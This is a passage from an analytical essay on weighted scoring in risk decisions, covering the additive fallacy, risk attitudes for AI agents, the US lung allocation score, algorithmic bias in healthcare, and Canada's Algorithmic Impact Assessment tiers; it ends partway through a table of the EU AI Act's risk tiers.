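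No pass mark works when two factors cancel each other. Keeling imagines a bomb that explodes only if its two switches are in different positions. Both are now up, and two villains each plan to flip one. There is reason to panic if exactly one of them gets past the guards. To see why a weighted sum fails, write each factor as 1 if the villain gets through and −1 if not, with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and a pass mark $t$:

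$$w_1 + w_2 < t, \qquad -w_1 - w_2 < t, \qquad w_1 - w_2 \ge t, \qquad -w_1 + w_2 \ge t$$

Adding the first two inequalities gives $0 < 2t$, which contradicts the sum of the last two, $0 \ge 2t$. Defenders of adding reply that the real reason to panic is that the bomb will explode, and that only such ultimate reasons need to add up. This answers the bomb example, but a clinic's form lists things that staff can check, such as signatures, and there is no agreed list of ultimate reasons to replace them.

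In the best reply to Kagan, *The Significance of Value Additivity*, Brown (2020) argues that the supposed counterexamples to additivity rely on a careless kind of addition. Kant, for example, thought it better for a virtuous person to be happy but for a vicious person to be unhappy. Adding a fixed value for happiness to a fixed value for virtue can't express this. Brown shows that this kind of addition fails anyway, because it counts overlapping parts twice. A claim combined with itself is just the same claim, but it would have to have twice its own value, which is possible only if every value is zero.

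Brown's corrected method adds the value of "she is virtuous" to the value of "either she isn't virtuous or she is happy". These parts don't overlap, and with suitable values they add up to what Kant wanted. Brown is right that adding, defined this way, rules out very little. But the method works because one of the parts already contains the interaction between happiness and virtue. A form with separate lines for the signature and the information has no such part. The clinic can apply the same idea by rating informed consent as a single item, and the hospital could similarly add a term to its formula for danger and refusal together.

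### Who takes the risk and who gains

The clinic adds 20 points because the man next door gains nothing from the fire. In 2003, Hansson proposed a more demanding standard, under which exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only as part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. The man may put the clinic's staff at some risk by driving past every day, and he may go there himself when he is ill. The fumes might be acceptable if everyone in the district bears similar risks and gains from the arrangement, even though he gains nothing from this fire. But if his street already has the motorway and the landfill, the same fumes might add too much to the burdens he bears.

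A score for a single act can't distinguish these situations unless someone enters the other risks the affected person bears. This is hard but possible. A city could keep a running total of the risks on each street, and a regulator could score whole systems of risk by how the worst-off residents fare. Where such records exist, designers can solve the problem by adding a term to the score.

Hansson also objects to making consent a strict requirement, because giving everyone a veto would produce a "society of stalemates". One resident could block any road or hospital. For risks that fall on whole communities, this is a good argument for treating missing consent as a serious drawback that other considerations can sometimes outweigh, as a weighted score does.

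Moral questions also remain when risk is spread evenly. Suppose the clinic's savings give all 20,000 people in the district slightly better care but expose each of them to a 1-in-10,000 chance of death. Many would accept that, as they accept the slightly greater danger of cycling to a shop instead of walking. But on average two people will die so that the rest can have a small benefit. Contractualists, who hold that moral rules must be ones nobody could reasonably reject, disagree about such cases. Some judge a rule by each person's prospects beforehand, and others by what each person ends up with, so a clinic that scores only people's prospects has already sided with the first group.

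### Whose attitude to risk?

Asking for consent also lets the patient's attitude to risk affect the decision. If even a tiny chance of death frightens her, she can refuse the injection. The neighbour's attitude has no effect, because the clinic assigns 10 points to his 1-in-10,000 chance of death whether he is reckless or timid.

Thoma, in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, argues that designers of AI agents face this issue on a large scale, often without noticing. Designers usually write a function that rates outcomes and have the agent maximise the function's expected value. This makes the agent risk-neutral, so it evaluates options only by their average result and ignores how widely the possible results vary.

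Thoma's main example is a rescue centre run by software. It can send its team to an accident where they will certainly save one person, or to another where they are equally likely to save three people or none. A risk-neutral centre takes the gamble, which saves 1.5 people on average. It would do so even at a 34% chance of saving three, because the average would be 1.02, still more than one. Everyone can agree that saving three is better than saving one, that saving one is better than saving none, and that every life counts equally. Thoma thinks a reasonable person could still choose to save one for certain.

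The choice looks different to a regulator who must settle a hundred such cases at once. Always taking the gamble at 50% odds saves 150 people on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than the 100 that the safe policy guarantees. Thoma finds the same pattern with a self-driving car. If the car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing one pedestrian, and if it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. Over 100,000 such cases, staying in lane kills 300 people on average, while changing lanes kills 200 on average and has only about a 0.7% chance of killing more than 250.

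So the right attitude to risk seems to depend on whether the software acts for its user or for whoever controls thousands of copies of it. Designers who make their agents risk-neutral have tacitly assumed the latter, which is a moral commitment even if they were only following the standard mathematics.

The case for risk neutrality is weaker when the gamble is less favourable. If the gamble had a 34% chance of success, taking it in each of a hundred cases would save fewer people than the safe policy about 46% of the time. The regulator would need far more cases before always gambling became almost certain to save more people. Thoma's figures also assume that the cases are independent. Cars that run the same software may all make mistakes on the same kind of road, and those mistakes won't average out.

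Designers can build caution into a score. They could make each additional life saved add a little less to it, as long as nobody takes this to mean that the third person's life is worth less. They could also let users choose how cautious the score should be, or adopt the most cautious attitude that a reasonable person might have. But they can't satisfy both the user who would save one person for certain and the regulator who counts deaths across the country. It also seems unfair to hold users responsible for gambles that make sense only to a regulator, or to hold designers responsible for extra deaths that result from respecting users' caution. Thoma sees no obvious solution and suggests that the answer may vary with the context.

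### When people doubt their moral theory

The clinic's managers may be unsure whether consent deserves 30 points, a strict constraint or no independent weight at all. One popular proposal, which philosophers call maximising expected choiceworthiness, extends the arithmetic to this uncertainty. A decision-maker estimates how likely each moral theory is to be correct, rates every option by the strength of the reasons each theory gives for choosing it, and picks the option with the highest expected rating.

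To test it, van de Poel imagines a government deciding on a lockdown during the COVID-19 pandemic. The figures are invented, and higher figures are better.

| | Utilitarian (30% likely) | Social justice (50%) | Libertarian (20%) | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lockdown | 30 | 10 | 60 | 26 |
| Partial lockdown | 50 | 20 | 5 | 26 |
| Full lockdown | 20 | 50 | 0 | 31 |

Full lockdown wins, but only if the theories share a scale. If we multiply all the libertarian ratings by 1.5, libertarians still rank the options in the same order and with the same relative gaps. But the option of no lockdown now scores 32 and beats full lockdown. The government has no basis in libertarianism for choosing between the two sets of numbers.

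A government could defend a full lockdown, a partial one or none, depending on which respectable rule it used. Following the most likely theory also leads to a full lockdown. Giving each option one, two or three points according to its rank under each theory leads to a partial lockdown, as does comparing the options in pairs. Choosing the option whose worst rating is highest leads to no lockdown. Choosing the option most likely to be permissible results in a tie between a full lockdown and none.

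van de Poel's main objection concerns justification. A government that closes the schools should be able to explain why, in terms of moral reasons. "Full lockdown scored 31, and you can check our calculation" isn't such an explanation. Supporters can answer that people accept elections because of the procedure, whatever the reasons behind each vote. But voters take part in an election, whereas this calculation uses one decision-maker's confidence in each theory. The government could also keep a record of the parts and point out that 25 of the 31 points come from protecting the vulnerable. That is better, though the 25 is half of 50 only because the minister is 50% confident in the social justice theory, and the minister's confidence isn't a reason for closing a school.

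The objection applies to only some weighted sums. Van de Poel accepts that weighing the reasons for and against an option can justify a decision. The clinic can therefore defend ranking the injection above the incinerator by saying that the patient agreed and the man didn't. It would lose that defence if the 30 points it gives consent were a compromise between managers who think consent matters enormously and others who think it matters only for its effects.

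Van de Poel instead recommends treating moral theories as sources of different reasons that may all be relevant, and deliberating until judgments and principles fit together. Uncertainty can then create its own reasons, for example to prefer a decision that the government can reverse. One technique, which Hansson calls hypothetical retrospection, is to imagine a decision's possible results and ask whether it would still seem acceptable afterwards. The clinic's managers would imagine that the man next door has died and that they must explain the fire to his family. Van de Poel would have them try this from the standpoint of each credible theory and avoid any result that is unacceptable under at least one of those theories. He concedes that this may rule out every option or leave several, and that a calculation might then help the managers.

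## What happened when hospitals ranked patients by one score?

A donor lung stays usable only for hours, so a transplant service has to know in advance which patient comes first. In the United States, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the order, under a federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA). Since March 2023, OPTN has ranked patients who need a lung by a single score. Patients with higher scores get earlier offers.

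### From 36 classes to one total

Before the change, a computer sorted patients into classes and ranked them by medical priority only within each class. *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021), the paper that proposed the new system to OPTN's board, lists 36 classes. Among patients within 250 nautical miles of the donor hospital, those with the donor's own blood type came ahead of those with a different but compatible type. Distance and blood type therefore had lexical priority over urgency, so a patient 251 nautical miles away and close to death came after one 249 nautical miles away who could have waited for months.

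The composite allocation score, a weighted sum out of 100, replaced the classes. OPTN changed the weights in May 2026.

| Consideration | Maximum from March 2023 | Maximum from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Survival on the waiting list (one year) | 25 | 23.61 |
| Survival after the transplant (five years) | 25 | 23.61 |
| Biology: blood type, antibodies and height, a third each | 15 | 14.17 |
| Patient access: mostly for patients under 18, the rest for people who once donated an organ | 25 | 23.61 |
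| Placement efficiency: distance between the two hospitals | 10 | 15 |

The points for biology go to patients who can accept few donors. A rating scale for each consideration sets how much of the maximum a patient gets. The scale for survival after the transplant is a straight line, so every expected day adds the same amount, but the scale for survival on the waiting list is a steep curve. On the 2023 weights, a patient expected to live 90 days of the next year without a transplant gets 10.7 points, and one expected to live 300 days gets 0.8. Miller and Alcorn defend the curve on grounds of equity, because losing a day removes a quarter of the remaining chances of an offer for someone who can wait four days, but only 1% for someone who can wait a hundred.

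### How the committee chose the weights

OPTN's lung committee, which includes transplant specialists and patient representatives, first asked how much weight the old rules had in effect given each factor. *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy* (Stewart, Wood and colleagues, 2021) fitted a points formula to the order in which the old system had ranked patients. For adult donors, the formula gave proximity 81% of the weight and medical priority 10%. Nobody had chosen those weights, which resulted from the 250-mile circle.

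The committee then wanted to know what people thought the weights should be. In a 2020 survey, 196 patients, professionals and members of the public used the analytic hierarchy process, in which people compare considerations two at a time and software turns the comparisons into weights. Suppose someone judges survival three times as important as distance and six times as important as past donation, and distance twice as important as past donation. Their weights are in the ratio 6 to 2 to 1, or about 67%, 22% and 11%.

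The UK government's objection to weights based on importance alone could also be made against this survey. Its respondents were a small group of volunteers. Most ranked efficiency low, but those connected with organ procurement organisations, which recover organs and offer them to hospitals, did not.

The committee adopted the survey respondents' weights of 20% for children and 10% for efficiency, but it changed others. Respondents favoured about 12% for people who had once donated an organ. The committee gave them 5%, partly because they very rarely need a lung and a higher weight would have meant less weight for something else. Miller and Alcorn also report a survey weight of about 40% for biology, which is hard to reconcile with their other survey figures because the total would exceed 130%. The committee chose 15% for biology. Modelling suggested that too much weight on biology would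 leave patients with blood types A and AB with worse access than those with O and B.

In *Expected effect of the lung Composite Allocation Score system on US lung transplantation*, Valapour, Lehr and colleagues (2022) simulated the 2018 and 2019 waiting list ten times under the old rules and ten times under each of six versions of the score. The old rules led to 435 deaths on the waiting list, and the six versions led to between 231 and 280.

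The version with the fewest deaths gave survival on the waiting list twice the weight of survival after the transplant. The committee chose equal weights instead, which resulted in 260 deaths in the simulation. According to Miller and Alcorn, equal weights did best when survival before and after the transplant were counted together.

In the simulations, when the two kinds of survival had equal weights, raising the weight on efficiency from 10% to 15% shortened the median distance from 353 to 283 nautical miles but added nine deaths. A committee can see and debate this trade-off, which is an advantage over a system that gave distance 81% of the weight without anyone intending it.

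### Fewer deaths, and a mistake about blood type O

The forecast of fewer deaths seems to have been right, at least in direction. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), a review of the early evidence, reports higher transplant rates, lower mortality on the waiting list and no drop in short-term survival after transplant. Short patients, women and some patients with many antibodies appear to have benefited. ConsultantLive's *Lung transplant waitlist outcomes improved after 2023 allocation system change* describes a study, presented at a 2025 conference, that found better outcomes, especially among the sickest patients.

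A before-and-after comparison can't isolate a reform's effect, and transplant practice was changing in other ways too. An HRSA official told the committee in November 2025 that the improvements couldn't be attributed to the new system alone. The simulation had predicted a lower overall transplant rate because less urgent patients would wait longer, but the rate rose.

It made a more harmful mistake about blood type O. Patients with type O can normally accept lungs only from type O donors, but type O lungs can go to patients of any blood type. Under the old classes, a type O lung went first to type O patients nearby. The score replaced that priority with some points for type O patients. Valapour and colleagues predicted that the transplant rate for type O patients would rise from 1.54 per patient-year to at least 1.84.

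Neeraj Sinha, an employee of an OPTN member institution, commented on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* that the rate fell significantly instead. Sinha thought the simulation had underestimated the effect of losing the old priority for identical blood types.

OPTN corrected the score on 27 September 2023 without touching the weight for blood type, which was 5 before and after. It changed the rating scale. The original scale was a steep curve, as the scales for antibodies and height still are. If $x$ is the share of donors a patient can't accept, the 2023 formula for each of those two is

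$$5 \times \frac{100^{x} - 1}{99}$$

A patient who can't accept half of all donors gets only 0.45 of the 5 possible points. Type O patients can accept only type O donors, who make up about half of American donors, so they would get roughly that much on such a curve. The correction gave every type O patient the full 5 points.

The hospitals knew their patients' blood types, but the designers had given blood type too few points in the score. Sinha says the correction improved transplant rates for type O patients, but OPTN (2025) reports that in October 2025 the committee was planning further changes for them, and the 2026 review still lists them among the disadvantaged.

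### Lungs that skipped the list

HRSA then raised a different problem, and OPTN's board decided to deal with it first. Procurement organisations were increasingly allocating lungs out of sequence, passing over patients with higher scores. About 15% of lungs were allocated this way in 2024. *Allocation Out of Sequence in Lung Transplant* (Halpern, Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that the practice was associated with medically complex lungs going to less urgent patients. Some of these lungs might otherwise have gone unused, and one committee member argued that some skipping is necessary for that reason.

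The score may have encouraged skipping by mixing near and distant patients at the top of the list. In the committee's modelling, the first 25 patients on a typical list were spread over 16 hospitals. One member calculated that working through 20 patients can take 11 hours, because hospitals get an hour to answer the first notification and then half an hour for each patient (OPTN, 2025). A coordinator trying to place a deteriorating lung has good reason to phone a hospital that usually accepts.

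The number of hospitals to phone depends on the whole list of patients, so a score that rates each patient separately can't include it. Distance is only a rough substitute, because five nearby patients may be at one hospital or at five.

The committee and HRSA disagreed about how much the score had contributed to the fall in compliance. HRSA pointed out that compliance had fallen in the Northeast and Midwest, where the new system had changed allocation most, but not in the West, where it had changed little. Committee members replied that nobody had shown why coordinators were skipping patients, and that compliance had improved over the previous two months with no change to the rules.

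### What the extra points for efficiency did

On 17 November 2025, the committee considered three ways to favour nearby patients more strongly. Twelve members voted to change nothing and keep watching the trend. When the vice chair asked which option they would pick if the board insisted on a change, nine chose a weight of 15% for efficiency with a new distance scale, and three abstained. Three days later, the board adopted that option as an emergency measure by 30 votes to 2, according to the meeting summary (OPTN, 2025). The change took effect on 7 May 2026 and reduced every other weight by about 5.6%.

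Suppose patient P has 60 points before efficiency is counted and earns half of the efficiency credit. Patient Q has 56.5 points before efficiency but earns 80% of the credit, because Q's hospital is closer to the donor. If these efficiency ratings stay the same, the new weights reverse the two patients' order.

| | Other points | Efficiency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, old weights | 60.0 | 5.0 | 65.0 |
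| Q, old weights | 56.5 | 8.0 | 64.5 |
| P, new weights | 56.7 | 7.5 | 64.2 |
| Q, new weights | 53.4 | 12.0 | 65.4 |

P's lead on the other considerations shrinks from 3.5 points to 3.3, while Q's lead on efficiency grows from 3 to 4.5. Q moves ahead of P once the weight for efficiency passes about 11.5%. P's 3.5 points count the same whether they come from greater urgency, a rare set of antibodies or a better chance of surviving five years after the operation. Someone who thinks distance should outweigh one of these but not another can't get that result by changing the weight for efficiency.

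The efficiency ratings also changed, and for distant patients this mattered more than the change in weight. Under the formulas in OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025), a patient 400 nautical miles from the donor used to get 8.4 points for efficiency, and one 1,000 miles away got 7.2. Now the closer patient gets 12.75 and the farther one gets 3.75, so the extra 600 miles lowers a patient's score by 9 points instead of 1.3.

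In a hypothetical case, two adults differ only in urgency and distance. One is 1,000 miles away and is expected to live 90 days of the next year without a transplant. The other is 400 miles away and is expected to live 300. The more urgent patient used to lead by 8.7 points and now leads by 0.4. If OPTN had raised the weight on efficiency but kept the old distance scale, the lead would still be about 7.5. Several public comments object to moving five points from patients' medical needs to efficiency, but a weight sets only the maximum a consideration can contribute, and how far it separates two patients depends on the scale.

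The committee's simulation predicted that the option the board adopted would shorten journeys by about 100 miles, and that the first 25 patients would be at 14 hospitals instead of 16. It also showed slightly more deaths on the waiting list, though the difference was within the margin of error, and possibly fewer transplants for children and the shortest patients. The expected gains and harms were both modest.

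HRSA argued that lungs should reach patients in an orderly way, and said that out-of-sequence allocation had affected about 90% of people on the waiting list. This is a serious complaint, because points for blood type don't help a patient whom the coordinator skips. The case for treating it as an emergency was weaker. By the time the board voted, skipping had already fallen most of the way back to its pre-2023 level, and the change then took more than five months to take effect.

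Reducing all the other weights in proportion is a choice about which patients lose points to efficiency, though it may look neutral. Type O patients lost 0.28 of the 5 points they had gained in 2023. Sinha would restore the old weights. If efficiency must stay at 15%, he would take the whole increase from children's points, lowering them from 20 to 15. He argues that even then no adult could overtake a child.

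The formula doesn't support this. Under Sinha's proposal, an adult with five days to live would get about 24 points for urgency, while a teenager expected to live 300 days would get 0.8 for urgency and 15 for age. If they were alike in everything else, the adult would come first, even if the teenager got the full 20 points for age. Proportional cuts allow a board to avoid discussing the moral question of whether that is the right result.

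The emergency change expires after twelve months unless the board adopts, amends or replaces it. OPTN (2026) invited public comments from 20 May to 3 July 2026, after the new weights took effect. The board took no vote on lungs in the open part of its June meeting, according to OPTN's (2026) summary. OPTN plans to track deaths, transplants and skipped patients by blood type, height, age and distance, which should show whether particular groups are faring worse. But at the committee's meeting, a specialist from the national transplant registry warned that too few patients die on the waiting list for a small effect to show up quickly.

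### Disadvantages that multiply

The registry's staff also warned about patients with several disadvantages at once. Short patients, most of whom are women, wait longer, and those who also have blood type O are even worse off. The score adds these two disadvantages together, although their effects multiply.

On the 2023 scale, two patients who can accept the same share of donors can get different points for antibodies and height. Suppose antibodies rule out 75% of donors for one patient, whose height rules out none. For another patient, antibodies rule out half of donors and height rules out half. If antibodies and height are unrelated, both patients can accept a quarter of donors, but the first gets 1.55 points and the second gets 0.91.

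This is a real case of the additive fallacy that Kagan described, and it is fairly easy to repair. OPTN could estimate the share of donors that each patient can accept, taking all the obstacles together, and give points for that. The repaired score would still be a single number. P and Q would still pose a problem, because the trade-off between distance and medical need would remain even if every rating were perfect.

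### When cost stands in for illness

A score can also fail because a rating measures the wrong thing. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied commercial software that hospitals used to find patients who needed extra help with chronic illness, including more attention from nurses and easier access to appointments. The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. At the hospital they studied, it automatically flagged the 3% of patients with the highest predicted costs for this extra help.

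At that cut-off, Black patients had about 26% more chronic conditions than White patients with the same score. The software didn't use race, but among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year, partly because they had more trouble getting treatment. The software therefore underestimated the needs of patients who had received too little care.

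The score predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so an auditor who compared predicted with actual costs would have found nothing wrong. The bias appeared only when the researchers compared the scores with separate measures of health, such as blood pressure and the number of active illnesses.

To measure its size, the researchers ran a simulation that replaced the healthiest White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. The Black share of flagged patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No hospital enrolled patients this way, and retraining the software had a smaller effect. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the researchers trained a model to predict cost, and 26.7% when they trained one to predict active chronic conditions.

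Keeping the considerations separate would not have prevented this failure. Separate predictions for the cost of drugs, hospital stays and doctor visits would have carried the same bias. The researchers and the manufacturer tested a fix that combined more information by predicting health as well as cost. Black patients had been sicker than White patients with the same score, and the fix reduced that gap by 84%.

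New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to the company behind the software as soon as the study came out. In 2024, a federal rule required health providers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce the risk of discrimination from decision tools that use characteristics such as race, sex or age. But checking for such a bias requires comparing the score with what it is supposed to represent, not just reading the formula.

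### A score of organ failure

The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score has both kinds of problem. To calculate it, doctors grade six organ systems, including the lungs, kidneys and brain, from 0 to 4 and add the grades. Intensive care units have used the score since the 1990s to describe how ill their patients are. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many American plans for rationing ventilators used it to estimate who was likely to survive.

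A score used for that purpose needs to be well calibrated. Among patients with a predicted 30% risk of death, about 30% should die, and this should hold within each racial group. Ashana, Anesi and colleagues (2021), in *Equitably Allocating Resources during Crises*, tested SOFA on the records of more than 110,000 patients at 27 hospitals. It overestimated deaths among Black patients and underestimated them among White patients. In a simulated shortage, it would have wrongly kept 9.4% of all Black patients out of the highest-priority group. Sarkar, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities in the USA*, also found that SOFA and similar scores overestimated deaths among Black patients.

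Part of the explanation is creatinine, which builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. A level of 2 milligrams per decilitre adds two points whether the kidneys failed yesterday or have worked badly for years. Long-standing kidney disease is more common among Black Americans, so more of them get points for a condition that is less useful than sudden kidney failure for predicting whether they will survive the current illness. Ashana and colleagues found that leaving creatinine out of the score reduced the racial miscalibration.

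*Assessment of Disparities Associated With a Crisis Standards of Care Resource Allocation Algorithm* (Gershengorn, Holt and colleagues, 2021) found no link between patients' race or ethnicity and their priority scores at two Miami hospitals under a plan that used SOFA. This is reassuring about who would have received priority there, but it doesn't settle whether the score was accurate, because two groups can have the same average score while one has a much better chance of survival.

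Leaving creatinine out also doesn't solve the problems with adding the grades together. A total of 8 can mean that two organ systems have failed completely or that four are in moderate trouble, and these patients may have quite different prospects. Adding also treats one step on the blood clotting scale as equal to one step on the brain scale. SOFA-2, a 2025 update that revises the grades to reflect newer treatments, still adds six grades and still counts creatinine towards the kidney grade.

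## How do AI regulations sort systems into risk levels?

A lung score determines which patient comes first. Governments also use scores to decide how much checking software needs before officials may use it on anyone. Canada sets the level by adding up points, while the European Union relies mostly on lists of uses. Both methods assign a risk tier, so comparing them helps separate what is lost by scoring from what is lost by sorting into tiers.

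### How Canada adds up the points

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* took effect in 2019 and binds most federal departments. It covers software that makes an administrative decision about someone or helps an official make one. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) suggests the directive may extend to AI agents that delegate tasks or carry out transactions.

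Before launching such a system, a department must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. The Government of Canada's current version has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points in six areas.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Score from this area alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13% |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10% |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9% |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5% |
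| Impact | 20 | 52 | 31% |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 33% |

The level depends on the total as a percentage of 169. Level I (little to no impact) covers scores up to 25%, Level II (moderate) 26% to 50%, Level III (high) 51% to 75%, and Level IV (very high) 76% and above.

The impact area contains most of the moral considerations. It covers effects on rights, dignity, health and income, as well as how long these effects last and whether they are reversible. A system that gets all 52 points there and none anywhere else scores 31%, which is Level II, "moderate impact".

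No real system would look quite like this, because software that affects people so badly would almost certainly use personal data and score points for it. But it would need about 34 points from the other areas just to reach Level III. If it also scored the maximum for data, it would have 107 points, or 63%, and still be in Level III.

This loss comes from using a single total score, not from sorting systems into levels. Canada could keep all four levels and add a rule that puts any system with a "very high" impact on rights in at least Level III, whatever its total score.

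Officials set the points for each question by judging how significant it was compared with the others, according to the team that maintains the tool (Kaye, 2024, *AI Governance on the Ground*). They have adjusted the scoring as they added questions. Using personal data raises a system's score, which may explain why the data area can contribute slightly more than the impact area, though the impact area also covers privacy.

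### The discount for safeguards

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover safeguards such as audit trails and privacy protection. A department that gets at least 80% of these points may deduct 15% from its risk score.

A system with 90 risk points scores 53%, which puts it in Level III. The deduction lowers its score to 76.5 points, or 45%, which is Level II. The same happens to any system with between roughly 86 and 99 risk points. Good record-keeping and data protection can therefore move a system from Level III, where a human must make the final decision, to Level II, where the software may make it.

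The deduction gives departments a reason to build safeguards, which reduce risk, but it applies to the whole risk score whether or not those safeguards address what made the system risky. Consultation accounts for at most 10 of the 77 points, so a department can reach the 62 needed for the deduction without consulting anyone. The deduction is also all or nothing, so a department with 61 points gets none.

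If a department doesn't know the answer to a question, it must choose the option with the fewest points. A department that has found serious effects on people's health can therefore score higher than one that hasn't looked. The rule makes some sense at the design stage, when many answers are unknown and a high default would put ordinary projects in Level III or IV. It is harder to defend when the department repeats the assessment just before launch.

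Outside reviewers provide a partial check. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) tells them to compare the answers with the evidence, confirm the level, and, if they find discrepancies, stop until the department has dealt with them. But only systems in Level II or above need a reviewer, so a wrong answer that keeps a system in Level I can go unreviewed.

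### What a level requires

The main differences between levels are these, according to the directive's 2023 text and, for the number of reviewers, the 2025 guide:

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reviewers, at least | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Notice that software is involved | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description | Notice and a published description |
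| Explanation of decisions | General, published | To each person refused | To each person refused | To each person refused |
| Final decision | Software may make it | Software may make it | A human | A human |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

Some duties apply at every level, which limits the damage when a score is wrong. A department must test for bias, monitor the results, consult its lawyers and offer people any available way to challenge a decision. Someone who loses a benefit because of a Level I system can therefore still contest the decision. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's consultation draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), proposed adding a duty to record complaints, unexpected effects and cases where staff overrule the software, and to use these records to correct problems.

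No score leads to a ban under the directive. A system with all 169 points would need the Treasury Board's approval, two reviewers and a human to make each final decision.

Sorting scores into tiers loses more information. Level II covers totals from about 44 to 84 points, so a system's score can nearly double without adding any duties, and then a point or two more can require a human to make the final decision. Each level also has a fixed set of duties, so a system that scored 60 because it handles secret data from many sources gets the same duties as one that scored 60 because its mistakes are hard to reverse. A better scoring formula wouldn't fix this, because the department reduces the score to one of four levels before looking up its duties.

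### One task, two levels

Published assessments show how much can depend on a single answer. Canada's employment insurance program recalculates benefits when new information arrives. To reduce a backlog of these cases, officials trained a model to predict whether a recalculation would raise, lower or not change a benefit, so they could close the cases where it predicted no change.

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a one-off use on older claims shows 27 points and Level II. The department later scored a broader project to reduce the same kind of workload at 30 points, but only Level I. The later assessment used a newer questionnaire with a higher maximum, 126 points according to the Government of Canada's scoring table for that period, so its 30 points were a lower percentage of the maximum.

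| | One-off use | Broader project |
|---|---|---|
| Intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation | 3 | 0 |
| Type of automation | 3 | 2 |
| Connection to other IT systems | 0 | 4 |
| Everything else | 21 | 24 |
| Total | 27 | 30 |
| Level | II | I |

The first project required peer review and public notice, but the second did not. The department said on the first form that the work was in an area of intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation, and on the second that it was not. If it had answered yes both times, the second project would have scored 33 out of 126, or 26%, and gone into Level II. So an answer about publicity and lawsuits determined whether an expert had to review the model, though the model would have been the same either way.

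An expert could have questioned the department's ratings. The department rated the second project's impact on rights as "little to no impact" and explained that the model would reduce the backlog and ease officers' workload. Those are reasons to want the model, but they have no bearing on anyone's rights. The earlier form gave more detail about money. In it, the department estimated that people whose claims the model wrongly closed would lose a median of $300 and an average of $900. It rated this, too, as "little to no impact" on economic interests. That may have been fair for most claimants, but $900 matters a good deal to some people without a job, and the single point assigned for this impact can't show who they are.

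### Why the immigration tools all came out the same

By late 2023, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) had published seven assessments. IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), a reply to a member of parliament, lists them, and all seven are in Level II. The assessed tools include one for applications from spouses, one for privately sponsored refugees and one for people fleeing the war in Ukraine.

One of the seven tools sorts work permit applications from people already in Canada. It approves the eligibility of simple cases, sends the rest to officers and never refuses anyone. Officers still check whether each applicant is admissible and make the final decision. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) gives the tool 52 of 126 points, or 41%. The department agreed that the decisions had very high stakes, which added 4 points. It then rated the impact on rights, dignity, health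 and economic interests as "little to no impact", which added 1 point each.

These answers can be partly reconciled. The stakes of getting a work permit are high, but IRCC reasoned that a tool that only approves people can't hurt them. However, the questions concern the impacts of "the decision", and IRCC answered about the impacts of the tool. When a form can be read either way, departments can choose the reading that gives fewer points.

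The choice probably made little difference to the tool's level. The questions about impact seem to carry from 1 to 4 points each, since that range gives the area its published maximum of 42. If so, IRCC could have rated the effects on rights, dignity and health as "very high" and the tool would have scored 61, or 48%, which is still Level II. It would have reached the border of Level III only if IRCC had also given economic interests the top rating. The tool also got 4 points for connecting to other IT systems, 4 for using data from several sources and 4 for having been developed by a different part of the organisation, so each of these counted as much as the worst possible effect on rights.

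The tool also scored zero for secrecy. IRCC answered that the algorithm was not a "(trade) secret", but stated elsewhere on the form that it could not disclose the tool's rules to the public, to protect the integrity of the immigration system. An applicant who wants to know why her case is taking so long may not care whether a company or the government is keeping the rules secret.

Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, examined a similar tool for visitor visas, which was also rated Level II, with "little to no impact" on rights. They compared the assessment with applicants' Reddit discussions. Some applicants compared waiting times to estimate when they might hear back. One, who was pregnant, wanted her parents to come and support her before her due date and feared that another refusal would harm their chances later. Das and colleagues argue that waiting and uncertainty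 can harm people in ways the assessment doesn't capture.

The posts don't show that the tool caused anyone's delay, and people who post about visas online are probably more worried than most applicants. Even so, a tool that approves simple cases quickly affects who waits. IRCC left this effect out when it reasoned that the tool can't do harm because it can't refuse anyone. The omission came from officials' earlier decision about which effects to count, not from adding points or sorting into tiers.

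The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has since changed the questions, according to its *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025). It added one about people whom a system wrongly includes or overlooks, and another about whether people could suffer from *not* being subject to the system. It also changed "will likely" to "may" in questions about a decision's impact, and now asks departments to record which human rights frameworks they considered.

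The public can learn more from such written material than from the level. IRCC published an analysis of how one of its tools affected different groups. Kaye reports that this analysis helped immigration lawyers discover that country of origin, travel history and medical requests affected how the tool sorted applicants. They could not have learned this from the level, which was the same for all seven immigration tools.

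### The EU's lists

Although the EU's AI Act defines risk by probability and severity, nobody has to calculate either to place an ordinary system in a tier. Lawmakers set the tiers mainly by describing practices and uses. The European Commission usually presents four of them:

| Tier | What puts a system there | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | A practice the Act prohibits, such as social scoring | Nobody may sell or use it for that practice |
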